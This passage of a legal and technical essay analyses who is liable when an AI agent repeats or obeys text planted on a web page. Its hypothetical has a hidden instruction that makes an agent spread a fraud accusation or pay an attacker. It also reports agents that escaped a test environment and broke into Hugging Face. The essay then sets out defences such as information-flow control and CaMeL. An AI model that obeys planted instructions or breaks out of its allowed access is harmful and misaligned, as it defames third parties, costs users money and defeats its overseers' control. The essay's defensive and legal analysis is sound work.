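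The manager's request could matter too. Under the Tenth Circuit's version of the test, a service is responsible if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive" about the content. A request for a short report on a supplier does not do that. A request for every accusation against Ostrey comes closer, although it does not ask for false accusations.

### Did the attacker "provide" the text?

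An older Ninth Circuit case raises a different difficulty. Robert Smith, a handyman, emailed a website about stolen art to say that Ellen Batzel, a lawyer he had worked for, owned paintings he believed the Nazis had looted. Ton Cremers, who ran the site, made small changes to the email and sent it to his mailing list. Smith later said he would never have written the email if he had known Cremers would publish it.

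In *Batzel v. Smith*, Berzon (2003) held that Cremers had not developed the email by choosing and lightly editing it, since he had kept its "basic form and message". But section 230 covers only information that another person "provided", and she read this to mean provided for publication online. The test is whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would conclude that the author meant the information to be published online. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to apply this test to what Cremers knew.

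The newsletter about Ostrey should easily meet this part of the statute, because the attacker put the accusation on a public website. Berzon did think that "provided" suggests some active role in supplying the material, and here the agent fetched the page without anyone sending it. But search engines also fetch pages, and courts have protected them. The hidden instruction strengthens the supplier's case, because it is very clear evidence that the author wanted agents to spread the text. Oddly, this means a page built to manipulate agents fits this part of the statute better than an ordinary page does.

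The person who provides the text may not own the page it appears on. If the attacker had posted the accusation as a comment on a real trade newspaper's website, the attacker would still be the information content provider, and the newspaper could claim immunity for hosting the comment.

If an agent found an accusation in a private message in the manager's inbox and posted it on a public forum, however, the supplier would have no immunity, because a reasonable person would normally realise that the sender had not meant it for publication. The case is harder if an attacker's email contains a hidden command to forward it. The sender obviously wanted the email to spread, but a reasonable person who found the command would suspect an attack. Since Berzon wanted to protect people who write privately in good faith, a court might decide that an attacker cannot benefit from that concern and that the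 supplier is immune.

Judge Ronald Gould, dissenting in *Batzel*, would have denied immunity to anyone who actively selects a damaging item for publication, because selection gives it extra credibility. His rule would exclude most agents, because they choose a few pages from many. The majority answered that Congress had wanted to protect choices about what to remove, and that choosing what to include is no different in substance. The Supreme Court of California agreed and added that all republication transforms the original "in some sense".

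### Two rulings on one day

On 24 March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled on two lawsuits against Meta over advertisements for worthless Chinese stocks. He refused Meta immunity in *Bouck*, where he also remarked on Meta's automated review of advertisements, but granted it in *Suddeth*. The rulings differed because the plaintiffs accused Meta of different conduct.

The *Bouck* investors said the scammers had used three of Meta's advertising tools, which are described in the ruling extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). One chose the layout and images, another recombined an advertiser's pictures and text for different viewers, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and alter images. In their complaint, the investors counted at least 86 versions of advertisements featuring the same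 Bank of America strategist.

Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Seeborg cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement offering returns of 10 percent a week. The tool repeated the offer and added new lines, including a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tools would not have produced such language without "inspiration from the scammers", but held that it was "still the creation of Meta".

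In the Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the plaintiffs were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used in advertisements. They argued that Meta had developed the false message by "algorithmically amplifying" it, showing it to the people most likely to respond. They did not allege that Meta had helped make the advertisements. Judge Seeborg held that Meta had only helped distribute the message. He reasoned that the scammers alone had chosen to impersonate the plaintiffs and that Meta's targeting tools were neutral about content. He dismissed the complaint but gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend it.

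Not every court would agree about amplification. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and that section 230 did not protect them. If selection alone makes output the provider's own expression, section 230 may not cover an agent's output when the agent picks the newsletter from a page of search results, even if it quotes the newsletter exactly.

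*Bouck* is limited as a precedent. Section 230 is a defence that Meta had to establish, so at that stage the plaintiffs only had to allege facts that put it in dispute. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the ruling made no findings of fact and does not bind other courts. The plaintiffs' success on immunity also contributed to the dismissal in June. Eric Goldman's blog explains that their argument that Meta had made false statements turned the case into one about misstatements in connection with buying securities, and a federal statute bars most state-law class actions of that kind. Investors in two related cases have appealed a similar dismissal, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026), but their appeal concerns securities law and may not address immunity.

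The scammer's request in *Bouck* is the closest parallel to the attacker's page. Each is a stranger's text that leads a model to write something false. If the model adds a new falsehood, as in variant 4, Seeborg's reasoning clearly supports denying immunity. If it only restates the attacker's falsehood, the ruling is less helpful, because his best example was language that the tool's user had not supplied.

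### How much of an agent's output should be immune?

Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could mean that section 230 covers text a model copies word for word but not text it puts in its own words. This rule would be easy to apply, since a judge could compare the report with the newsletter. It also fits the ordinary meaning of "creation". But it is hard to reconcile with *Batzel*, where Cremers changed some of the words and kept his immunity.

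An exact quotation can also mislead. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) discusses a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things not to do. Every word came from the website, but the system had reversed the meaning. If exact quotation always guaranteed immunity, the immunity would cover the cases where attackers have the most control, because they would have written every word that reaches the reader.

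Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote section 230, takes a stricter view. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, quotes him as saying that the statute will be no defence when ChatGPT creates content that someone challenges as illegal, because a service must not have contributed to the content's creation or development. This is a natural reading of the statute's phrase "in whole or in part". Volokh adds that immunity for AI libel would leave the injured person with nobody to sue. His argument is strong for accusations the AI invents, which have no human author, but weaker for a planted claim, because Ostrey can in principle sue the attacker. The courts in *Zeran* and *Barrett* also accepted that a victim might have only the original author to sue.

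The best argument for protecting some AI output comes from the statute's definitions. An interactive computer service includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is a digest. Justice Neil Gorsuch used nearly the same words at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, suggesting that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting, and so fall outside the protection. An accurate summary of a web page would seem to fall inside it. But the definition only identifies who may claim immunity, and the information must still come from somebody else.

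Courts have already protected automatic excerpts. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune from liability for the short text under a search result. The text came from a list of Texas cases and ran the end of one entry, about indecency with a child, into the start of the next, about Colin O'Kroley's unrelated lawsuit. A reader could easily have connected him with the crime. The case is the best precedent for an agent that places two true items side by side. But Google only excerpted an existing page, whereas the agent in variant 4 writes an explanation that appears on no page.

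Fewer people now defend immunity under the existing statute. In 2023 the law professor Jess Miers argued that section 230 should protect ChatGPT and similar tools. By 2026 she had told Brown that developers at least partly create their systems' output, which puts them outside the statute. She now favours a new immunity designed for generative AI, and finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. The same reasoning could protect an agent's supplier from liability when an attacker defeats good defences. It would not protect a supplier that had no defences, whereas section 230 protects careful and careless companies alike. Brown opposes excluding all generative AI from section 230, because the facts vary so much between cases and small companies might find the legal risk too great.

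Henderson and colleagues think immunity depends on how a system works. A model that writes from patterns in its training data is unlikely to be immune, while one that can only quote existing pages probably is. A system that retrieves pages and then paraphrases or combines them, as the Ostrey agent does, falls in between, and a court would have to work out how much of the output came from the sources. The researchers also identify a bad incentive, because a company that trains its model on its own carefully written examples may make it safer but also makes the output look more like the company's speech. Relying on ratings from the public may preserve more immunity, but it gives outsiders a way to manipulate the model.

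One agent can produce all six variants, so its design alone cannot settle whether the laws cover its output. It makes more sense to decide sentence by sentence. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, draws a similar lesson from a 2022 Fourth Circuit ruling that a website compiling public records was not immune where its own processing had allegedly introduced the errors. Villanueva's main subject is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which users ask whether posts are true. X has a strong claim to immunity for the post and a much weaker one for Grok's answer. Likewise, if the manager asks whether the fraud story is true and the agent replies that it is, the confirmation is new information even if the agent then quotes the newsletter perfectly.

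On this approach, the quotation in variant 1 is probably immune in the United States, although the republication rule would otherwise make the supplier liable for it. The attributed paraphrase in variant 2 has a good claim to immunity under *Roommates.com* if it is accurate. Variant 3 is uncertain because the attacker supplied the accusation, but the agent presented it as its own finding and removed the only clue to its origin. A judge who follows Cox would call that creation, but one who focuses on the source of the falsehood might not. In variant 4, at least the invented explanation should not be immune. Immunity in variant 5 depends largely on whether the agent forwards the attacker's own words to the manager's contacts or writes the warning itself.

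### Fighting over immunity takes longer now

A company that claims immunity usually wants a judge to end the case before the other side can demand its internal documents. The Ninth Circuit made this harder in August 2026 with *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026). Meta had appealed a trial judge's refusal to dismiss several claims by states, school districts and individuals, and the court dismissed the appeals because it did not yet have jurisdiction to hear them. A company that loses an early argument about section 230 must now generally wait until the trial court has finished with the case before it can appeal.

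In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects to the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Cope argues that smaller services will have to pay for long lawsuits that section 230 ultimately bars, and will take down users' speech to avoid them. EPIC, a privacy organisation that supported the plaintiffs, welcomes the ruling because technology companies try hard to avoid handing over internal documents.

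The ruling matters more for agents than for ordinary websites because the law on agents is unsettled. A forum that hosts a stranger's post can still expect to win early in a lawsuit. The supplier of an agent that paraphrases third-party content may face a factual dispute about who contributed what, and would then have to produce its records of the pages the agent read and the drafts it wrote. Even a supplier that is eventually found immune could spend a lot on the litigation.

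Congress could settle the question. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny section 230 immunity to generative AI, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Henderson and colleagues observe that the attempt to exclude generative AI suggests the existing statute might protect some AI output.

### The European categories

The EU's Digital Services Act protects intermediaries under narrower conditions. It sorts their services into three categories, and one provider's services can fall into different categories.

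| Category | What the provider may do | Does the Ostrey agent fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | Carry a user's information or give access to a network, without starting the transmission, choosing the recipient, or selecting or changing the information | No, because it selects and rewrites what it delivers |
| Caching | Keep temporary copies of a user's information, unchanged, only to speed up its delivery to other users | No, because a report is a new document made for one reader |
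| Hosting | Store information that a user provides and asks it to store, until it learns that the content is illegal and fails to act quickly | For files the manager uploads, but probably not for text the agent fetches or writes |

The supplier's best chance of protection is the hosting exemption. It could argue that the attacker, by using the agent to spread information, counts as a user who provided that information. But the attacker never asked the supplier to store anything. The Act's preamble also excludes information that comes from the provider itself, and the Munich court refused Google the hosting exemption for its AI Overviews.

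Even a genuine host can lose protection by taking an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. In *Google France* (2010), a case about search advertisements, the EU's Court of Justice said it was relevant whether Google had helped draft an advertisement's text. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it held that eBay took an active role if it promoted sellers' offers or helped improve their presentation. But in a 2021 ruling on YouTube, it held that automatically indexing and recommending videos did not prove that the platform knew about specific illegal videos.

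These cases distinguish writing content from distributing it, much as *Bouck* and *Suddeth* do, although the eBay ruling permits less promotion than *Suddeth* does. An agent that searches, selects, summarises and recommends does considerably more than YouTube's index. An agent that only retrieved a document from the manager's own storage would be much closer to an ordinary host.

Protection also has different consequences in Europe and the United States. A European host that receives a sufficiently clear complaint about illegal content must act on it or risk liability, and a court can order the host to stop an infringement even while it is exempt from damages. Under *Zeran*, Ostrey cannot make a US provider liable by complaining to it, and US courts have often refused to issue such orders as well. Under both section 230 and the European Act, a provider does not lose protection for looking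 for illegal content in good faith. If a supplier falls outside the Act's exemptions, its liability depends on national law, including the German rules on adoption.

If the agent posts its report on a social network, the network can claim the hosting exemption for the post because it stores the text at someone else's request. The supplier cannot claim the exemption, because its own software wrote the text.

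## If the agent obeys a planted instruction, whose act is it?

In variant 5 of the Ostrey example, a hidden instruction on the newsletter page gets the agent to email the fraud accusation to the purchasing manager's contacts. In variant 6, the instruction gets the agent to pay the attacker. The law on repeating words doesn't settle either case, because it assumes that somebody chose to pass the words on. Newspapers and bookshops intend to distribute what they print or sell, so courts only have to decide how far each is responsible for the contents. In variant 5, nobody at the manufacturer or the company that supplies its agent meant to send the emails. In variant 6, the harm is a loss of money that no statement caused.

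A court would therefore have to decide whose act it was. It could say that the attacker acted, using the agent as a tool, or that the manager or the manufacturer did, because the agent used their accounts with their permission. It could also say that only the attacker intended the act, and ask who was careless. These answers are compatible, since a court that convicts the attacker of fraud can still make a careless company pay for the damage.

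### The attacker's act, with somebody else's tool

Criminal law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through others who don't know what they are doing, under a doctrine called innocent agency. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held that the mother was guilty of murder, although the boy had played no part in her plan. A US federal statute similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they had done it themselves.

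An attacker who plants a demand for payment is in much the same position as the mother. Because the agent is not a person, a court may not need the doctrine, just as it needs no special rule to convict someone who kills with a trap. English lawyers once doubted whether deceiving a machine could be fraud. Parliament removed the doubt in the Fraud Act 2006, under which a false representation can count even if it is made only to a system that responds without human involvement.

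The doctrine applies only if the attacker intended the result, or at least had the state of mind the crime requires. Suppose a site owner who only wants to deter scrapers tells AI systems to return random numbers, and an agent then pays the wrong amount on an invoice. The site owner helped cause the payment but never meant anybody to lose money.

A clear case against the attacker doesn't settle who pays if the attacker can't be found, or whether anyone else was also at fault. A civil court could have asked whether the nurse was careless to leave an opium mixture within reach of a small child, whatever the mother had done.

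### The account holder's act

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law on people who act for others, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. On this approach, an email that the agent sends from the manager's account is the manager's, much as a letter would be if an office machine printed and posted it.

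Contract law has a more specific rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has enacted. Under § 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what the agents did. An electronic agent is a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person's review. An AI agent that places orders fits this definition, though the drafters had much simpler software in mind. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent.

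Suppose the hidden instruction told the agent to order twenty pumps from an honest dealer. The dealer receives an ordinary order from the manufacturer's account and ships the pumps. Under § 14, the manufacturer cannot escape the contract merely because no employee saw the order, but it could still argue under § 9 that the order was the attacker's act. The dealer has a good answer, because the manufacturer chose to let software place orders and the dealer could not see what the software had read.

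The attacker in variant 6 cannot use the same argument, because someone who obtains money by fraud has no right to keep it, however valid the payment looked. Electronic-agent law protects honest outsiders who relied on what a machine did, so it offers little guidance when the only outsider is the attacker.

The manufacturer might ask its bank for a refund. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most business transfers in the United States. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer even if the customer never authorised it. An agent that logs in with the manufacturer's own credentials will pass the procedure. An exception covers intruders who got in without using the customer's staff, systems or information, but the manufacturer gave the agent its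 credentials. The manufacturer would probably bear the loss at first and have to recover it from someone else.

Lawyers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for the idea that a company must answer for its AI. In 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the site said he couldn't, and the airline refused the discount. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

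*Moffatt* is less useful for hijacked agents than it looks. Air Canada's chatbot was giving a customer the airline's own information, and no outsider had tampered with it. The tribunal decided the case on negligence, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It didn't hold that everything a chatbot does is automatically its owner's act. The tribunal did reject the excuse that the software acted by itself, but it had no reason to consider the different excuse that a company would have if its agent had obeyed an attacker.

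### The Ninth Circuit chooses the user

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, had to decide whether an agent's actions were those of its user or of the company behind it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not welcome in its store, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and a similar California law. A trial judge issued a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August 2026 because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers.

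The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that this means a person, and that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. It then had to decide who had used the tool, and it chose the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) traces that choice to the way Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's reading might have made criminals of people who let an AI assistant shop for them.

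The choice was not obvious. At the hearing, according to a Reuters story carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. On 18 August, FindLaw notes, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

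The judges expressly limited their ruling. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions "in other contexts, including tort claims". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that they declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing a site. They were ruling on a preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit continues.

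The reasoning assumes that the user asked the assistant to shop on Amazon, so it fits a hijacked agent badly. Suppose a planted instruction sends the assistant into part of a website that its user has no right to enter. The user's browser still makes the contact, so a court that looked only at network traffic would again attribute the access to the user. But the user did not enter intentionally, and the judges' concern about criminalizing ordinary people would be even stronger. The attacker did intend the intrusion, but the attacker's computer never contacted the site, so under a test based only on traffic, nobody would have committed the offence.

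A court could avoid that result by asking who was directing the tool at the time. The federal rule against wilfully causing a crime would also help a prosecutor, because it covers an attacker who gets somebody else's software to gain the access. California's law is simpler to apply, since it expressly covers anyone who causes the access.

A court may also rule differently on agents that don't run on the user's computer. If the Ostrey agent runs on its supplier's servers and contacts websites from there, the supplier's machines do what only the user's browser did in *Amazon*. Ropes & Gray warns AI companies that such a design could change the result. Where the software runs may be a sensible test for a statute about entering computers, but it has little to do with who should bear the loss when an agent sends a libel or pays a thief.

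Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks where the ruling leaves users if Perplexity is not responsible. Amazon can still sue those users for breaking its terms of service. The manager in variant 5 has a similar problem, because a rule that treats every agent as its user's tool would make the manager responsible for emails they did not write or want.

### A libel from a hacked account

The law on hacked accounts is a useful comparison for variant 5. If a hacker steals a manager's password and posts a libel from the manager's account, the manager has not published it, because publication must be intentional or negligent. Ostrey might argue that a weak password made the publication negligent, but this would stretch the rule, because the hacker made the accusation and the manager knew nothing about it. The manager's position gets worse if they learn of the post and leave it up, like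 the tavern owner who left the slur on his wall.

A person who lets someone else run an account has less protection. In *Monir v Wood* (2018), an English judge held the chairman of a local party branch liable for a libellous tweet that a colleague had posted from the branch's account, because the chairman had left the colleague to run it.

The agent in variant 5 resembles the colleague because the manager gave it permission to use the email account, and it resembles the hacker's stolen password because an intruder decided to send these emails. The stolen password seems the closer comparison. The colleague in *Monir* was trying to do the job he had been given, whereas the agent was doing the attacker's job instead of the manager's. That distinction would not help the manager if the agent had sent the emails because of a vague request to "let people know about any problems".

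An employer is usually liable for a wrong that an employee commits while doing their job, even if the employer was careful. If a clerk carelessly believes a forged memo that appears to come from the boss and emails the accusation in it to fifty customers, the employer is usually liable. But this liability depends on a wrong by the employee, and software cannot commit one. A company that replaces the clerk with an agent might therefore escape liability it would otherwise have had.

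A court could close that gap by treating the agent's conduct as an employee's. Automating the job would then not leave the injured company worse off than if the manufacturer had used a person. But it is hard to decide when a language model has been careless. A reasonable clerk would notice some forgeries, but nobody knows what a "reasonable model" would notice, and a hidden instruction may be easy for one model to resist and hard for another. It seems more practical to ask whether the people who built the agent and set it up were careful.

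### Does the attacker's crime let everyone else off?

A company accused of negligence would blame the attacker. Courts sometimes hold that a criminal's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation between an earlier mistake and the harm, so the person who made the mistake is not liable.

Courts are much less likely to excuse a careless person because of someone else's crime if the carelessness was a failure to guard against that crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked while he went out for about two hours to fetch wallpaper, and a thief walked in and took a diamond bracelet. The English Court of Appeal made the decorator pay because the door should have been locked to keep thieves out. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies the same principle, so a crime does not excuse someone whose conduct was negligent partly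 because it made that crime likely.

The defence would answer with cases like *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987). Vandals set fire to an empty cinema, and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable, because it had not known that young people were getting in and lighting fires, and a remote possibility of crime did not require the owner to guard the building.

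Suppliers of agents can hardly claim, as the cinema owner could, that they had no reason to foresee the harm. Their industry has a name for the attack, tests for it and publishes the results. Not knowing which page holds the next attack does not excuse them, just as not knowing who the thief would be did not excuse the decorator.

Reasonable care is harder to define when no precaution stops every attack. The law doesn't require perfection. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm.

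Some invented numbers show how this could work for variant 6. Suppose the agent meets a planted demand for payment once in 10,000 tasks and obeys one demand in 100, losing $20,000 on average each time. The expected loss is 2 cents per task. Asking the manager to confirm every task might take ten seconds, which costs about 17 cents at $60 an hour, so a court would not expect it. If the software instead asks only before it pays someone the manufacturer has never paid, say in one task in 200, the cost falls to less than a tenth of a cent per task. A supplier that left out that check would look careless, even if its model resisted 99 percent of attacks.

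The example assumes the manager reads the request and refuses. People who see too many confirmations start clicking through them, which is another reason to reserve them for unusual payments. The same reasoning supports a check before the agent sends an accusation of crime to fifty people. Technical limits on what an agent may do after it reads outside text can be even less of a burden, because they do not depend on anyone's attention.

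Following common practice may not protect a supplier from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A supplier also can't rely on its model's average performance if it switched off protections like those that stopped every attack on Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's browser test.

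The type of loss also matters. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses and leave the parties to their contract, so the manufacturer in variant 6 may have to rely on its agreement with the agent's supplier. Ostrey has no contract with anyone involved in variant 5, but defamation law compensates damage to reputation, so the question of carelessness would arise within a defamation claim.

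### A California law and the Hugging Face lawsuits

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". An older rule also applies, which the California Legislature restated in its analysis of the bill: people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

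The section still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A supplier sued over variant 6 could not argue that the agent decided to pay on its own, but it could argue that the attacker caused the payment. So the law has more effect when an agent goes wrong without outside interference.

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. No one had planted an instruction, so no outside attacker shares the blame.

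A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST is seeking an injunction under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Its claims are not framed as negligence, although people have looked to the case to show when a company is liable for careless control of its agents. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the agents' access to Hugging Face "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", which is a more serious accusation than carelessness. Part of its case is that OpenAI disabled safeguards and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

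LASST probably had good reason to avoid the federal hacking statute. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general view that the statute does not cover such incidents, partly because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. English law may have the same gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that the basic hacking offence requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, so it may not cover someone who releases a dangerous system through negligence or recklessness.

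California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, addresses the question of care more directly. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces.

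If a court accepts the state's argument, the ruling could help people injured by hijacked agents, because the court would be treating earlier incidents as a warning that obliges a company to do more. A supplier whose agents had already obeyed several planted instructions would then find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the next incident. The comparison is limited because OpenAI was running its own experiment and could have stopped it, whereas the supplier of the Ostrey agent sold a product that customers use in ways it cannot watch closely. LASST also stresses that OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, so the case can't show how a court would divide blame between a company that makes a model and another that builds an agent on it.

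### Dividing the loss

The injured party will want to sue whoever could have prevented the harm, but must also be able to find them and collect damages. In the Ostrey example, the user is the purchasing manager, although a court would usually treat the manager's actions at work as the manufacturer's.

| Party | What could it have done? | Can the injured party find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Left the page alone | Often not |
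| User | Withheld access that a research task doesn't need, and read requests for confirmation | Yes |
| Deployer | Limited what the agent can send or pay after reading outside pages, and asked before unusual actions | Yes |
| Developer | Trained the model to resist, and told deployers how often it fails | Yes, but contracts may limit claims |

The attacker is the most to blame and should pay for all the harm if anyone can find them. Among the others, the deployer usually has the best chance to prevent the harm. It decides which tools the agent has and which actions need approval, and a check it adds once can protect thousands of customers. The developer can make every agent built on its model harder to hijack, but it may not know that one of them will have access to a bank account.

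Users can do less to prevent this than it might seem. The instruction in the newsletter was invisible in a browser, and the manager had asked only for a report. Still, the manufacturer was unwise to let a research assistant pay invoices without a limit. If the manufacturer ignored a recommended setting, or built the agent itself, it should bear much more of the loss.

A case about two car dealers suggests how a court might handle variant 6. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker got into the email account of a dealer selling twenty vehicles and sent the buyer false payment instructions. The buyer wired more than $700,000 to the hacker. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for a trial on whether each dealer failed to take ordinary care and how much that contributed to the loss. A court could ask the same about the manufacturer and its supplier, unless their contract had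 already settled who bears the loss.

Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, thinks that a company using a security tool built on somebody else's model is fully liable for any damage the tool does. He warns that suing the model's vendor afterwards rarely works, because the contract's disclaimers tend to hold. A supplier that tries to pass its losses on to the developer may face the same disclaimers, even if the model was the weakest part of the product.

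Those contracts don't bind Ostrey, which never signed one. In variant 5, a court may assign most of the blame to an attacker nobody can find. If each defendant pays only its own share, Ostrey loses the attacker's share. Under § 14 of the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment, someone who is liable for failing to protect another person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must also cover the wrongdoer's share. Not every state follows this rule. It can seem harsh to make a supplier that was 20 percent to blame pay for everything, but without the rule, a careless supplier pays less the better an attacker hides.

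## How can an agent be built to keep planted text apart from its own?

Training has made models less likely to obey planted instructions, but nobody can predict which instruction will work next. A supplier can instead assume that planted instructions will sometimes work, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. The main way to do this is information-flow control, in which software outside the model labels each piece of data by its source and enforces rules about where it may go.

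### Following the labels through the Ostrey report

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. In the Ostrey example, the purchasing manager's request is trusted and the newsletter is untrusted. The trade news and Ostrey's own website are untrusted too, because the integrity label depends on where a text came from, not on whether it is true.

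The software then carries the labels through every operation. Combining trusted data (T) with untrusted data (U) gives untrusted data, which computer scientists write as T ⊔ U = U. Confidentiality works similarly. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla. It is hard to tell which words in a model's context influenced its output. The output therefore takes the combined label of everything in the context, so after the agent reads one web page, everything it writes counts as untrusted.

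The last step is a check before any consequential action, such as sending an email or paying an invoice. Ordinary code looks at the label of the model's request and the labels of its details, such as the recipient and the amount. It allows the action only if

label(request) ⊔ label(detail 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(detail n) = T.

This code checks only labels, so persuasive text in a newsletter cannot change its decision. If the hidden instruction leads the model to request that emails be sent to the manager's contacts (variant 5) or a payment to the attacker (variant 6), the request carries the label U and the code refuses it.

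The code would also block a legitimate payment if the agent had read a web page first. When Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to an otherwise ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8 to 37.5 percent. Most designs therefore keep outside text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### A planner that never reads the page

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees outside text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. It stores each text under a name, and the privileged model sees only the name. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller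 to fetch the email as VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise it as VAR2, and show VAR2 to the user.

Willison gave no test results and called the proposal "pretty bad", because it would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers later found in the proposal. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to look up the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker. The purchasing manager would run the same risk by asking the agent to find Ostrey's bank details online and pay a deposit.

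DeepMind's CaMeL system keeps planted text apart by labeling data with its sources. Its planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program to carry out the request. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the sources of each value, and applies a policy before each action. One policy might let the agent email an address the user already trusts, but require approval for any other address.

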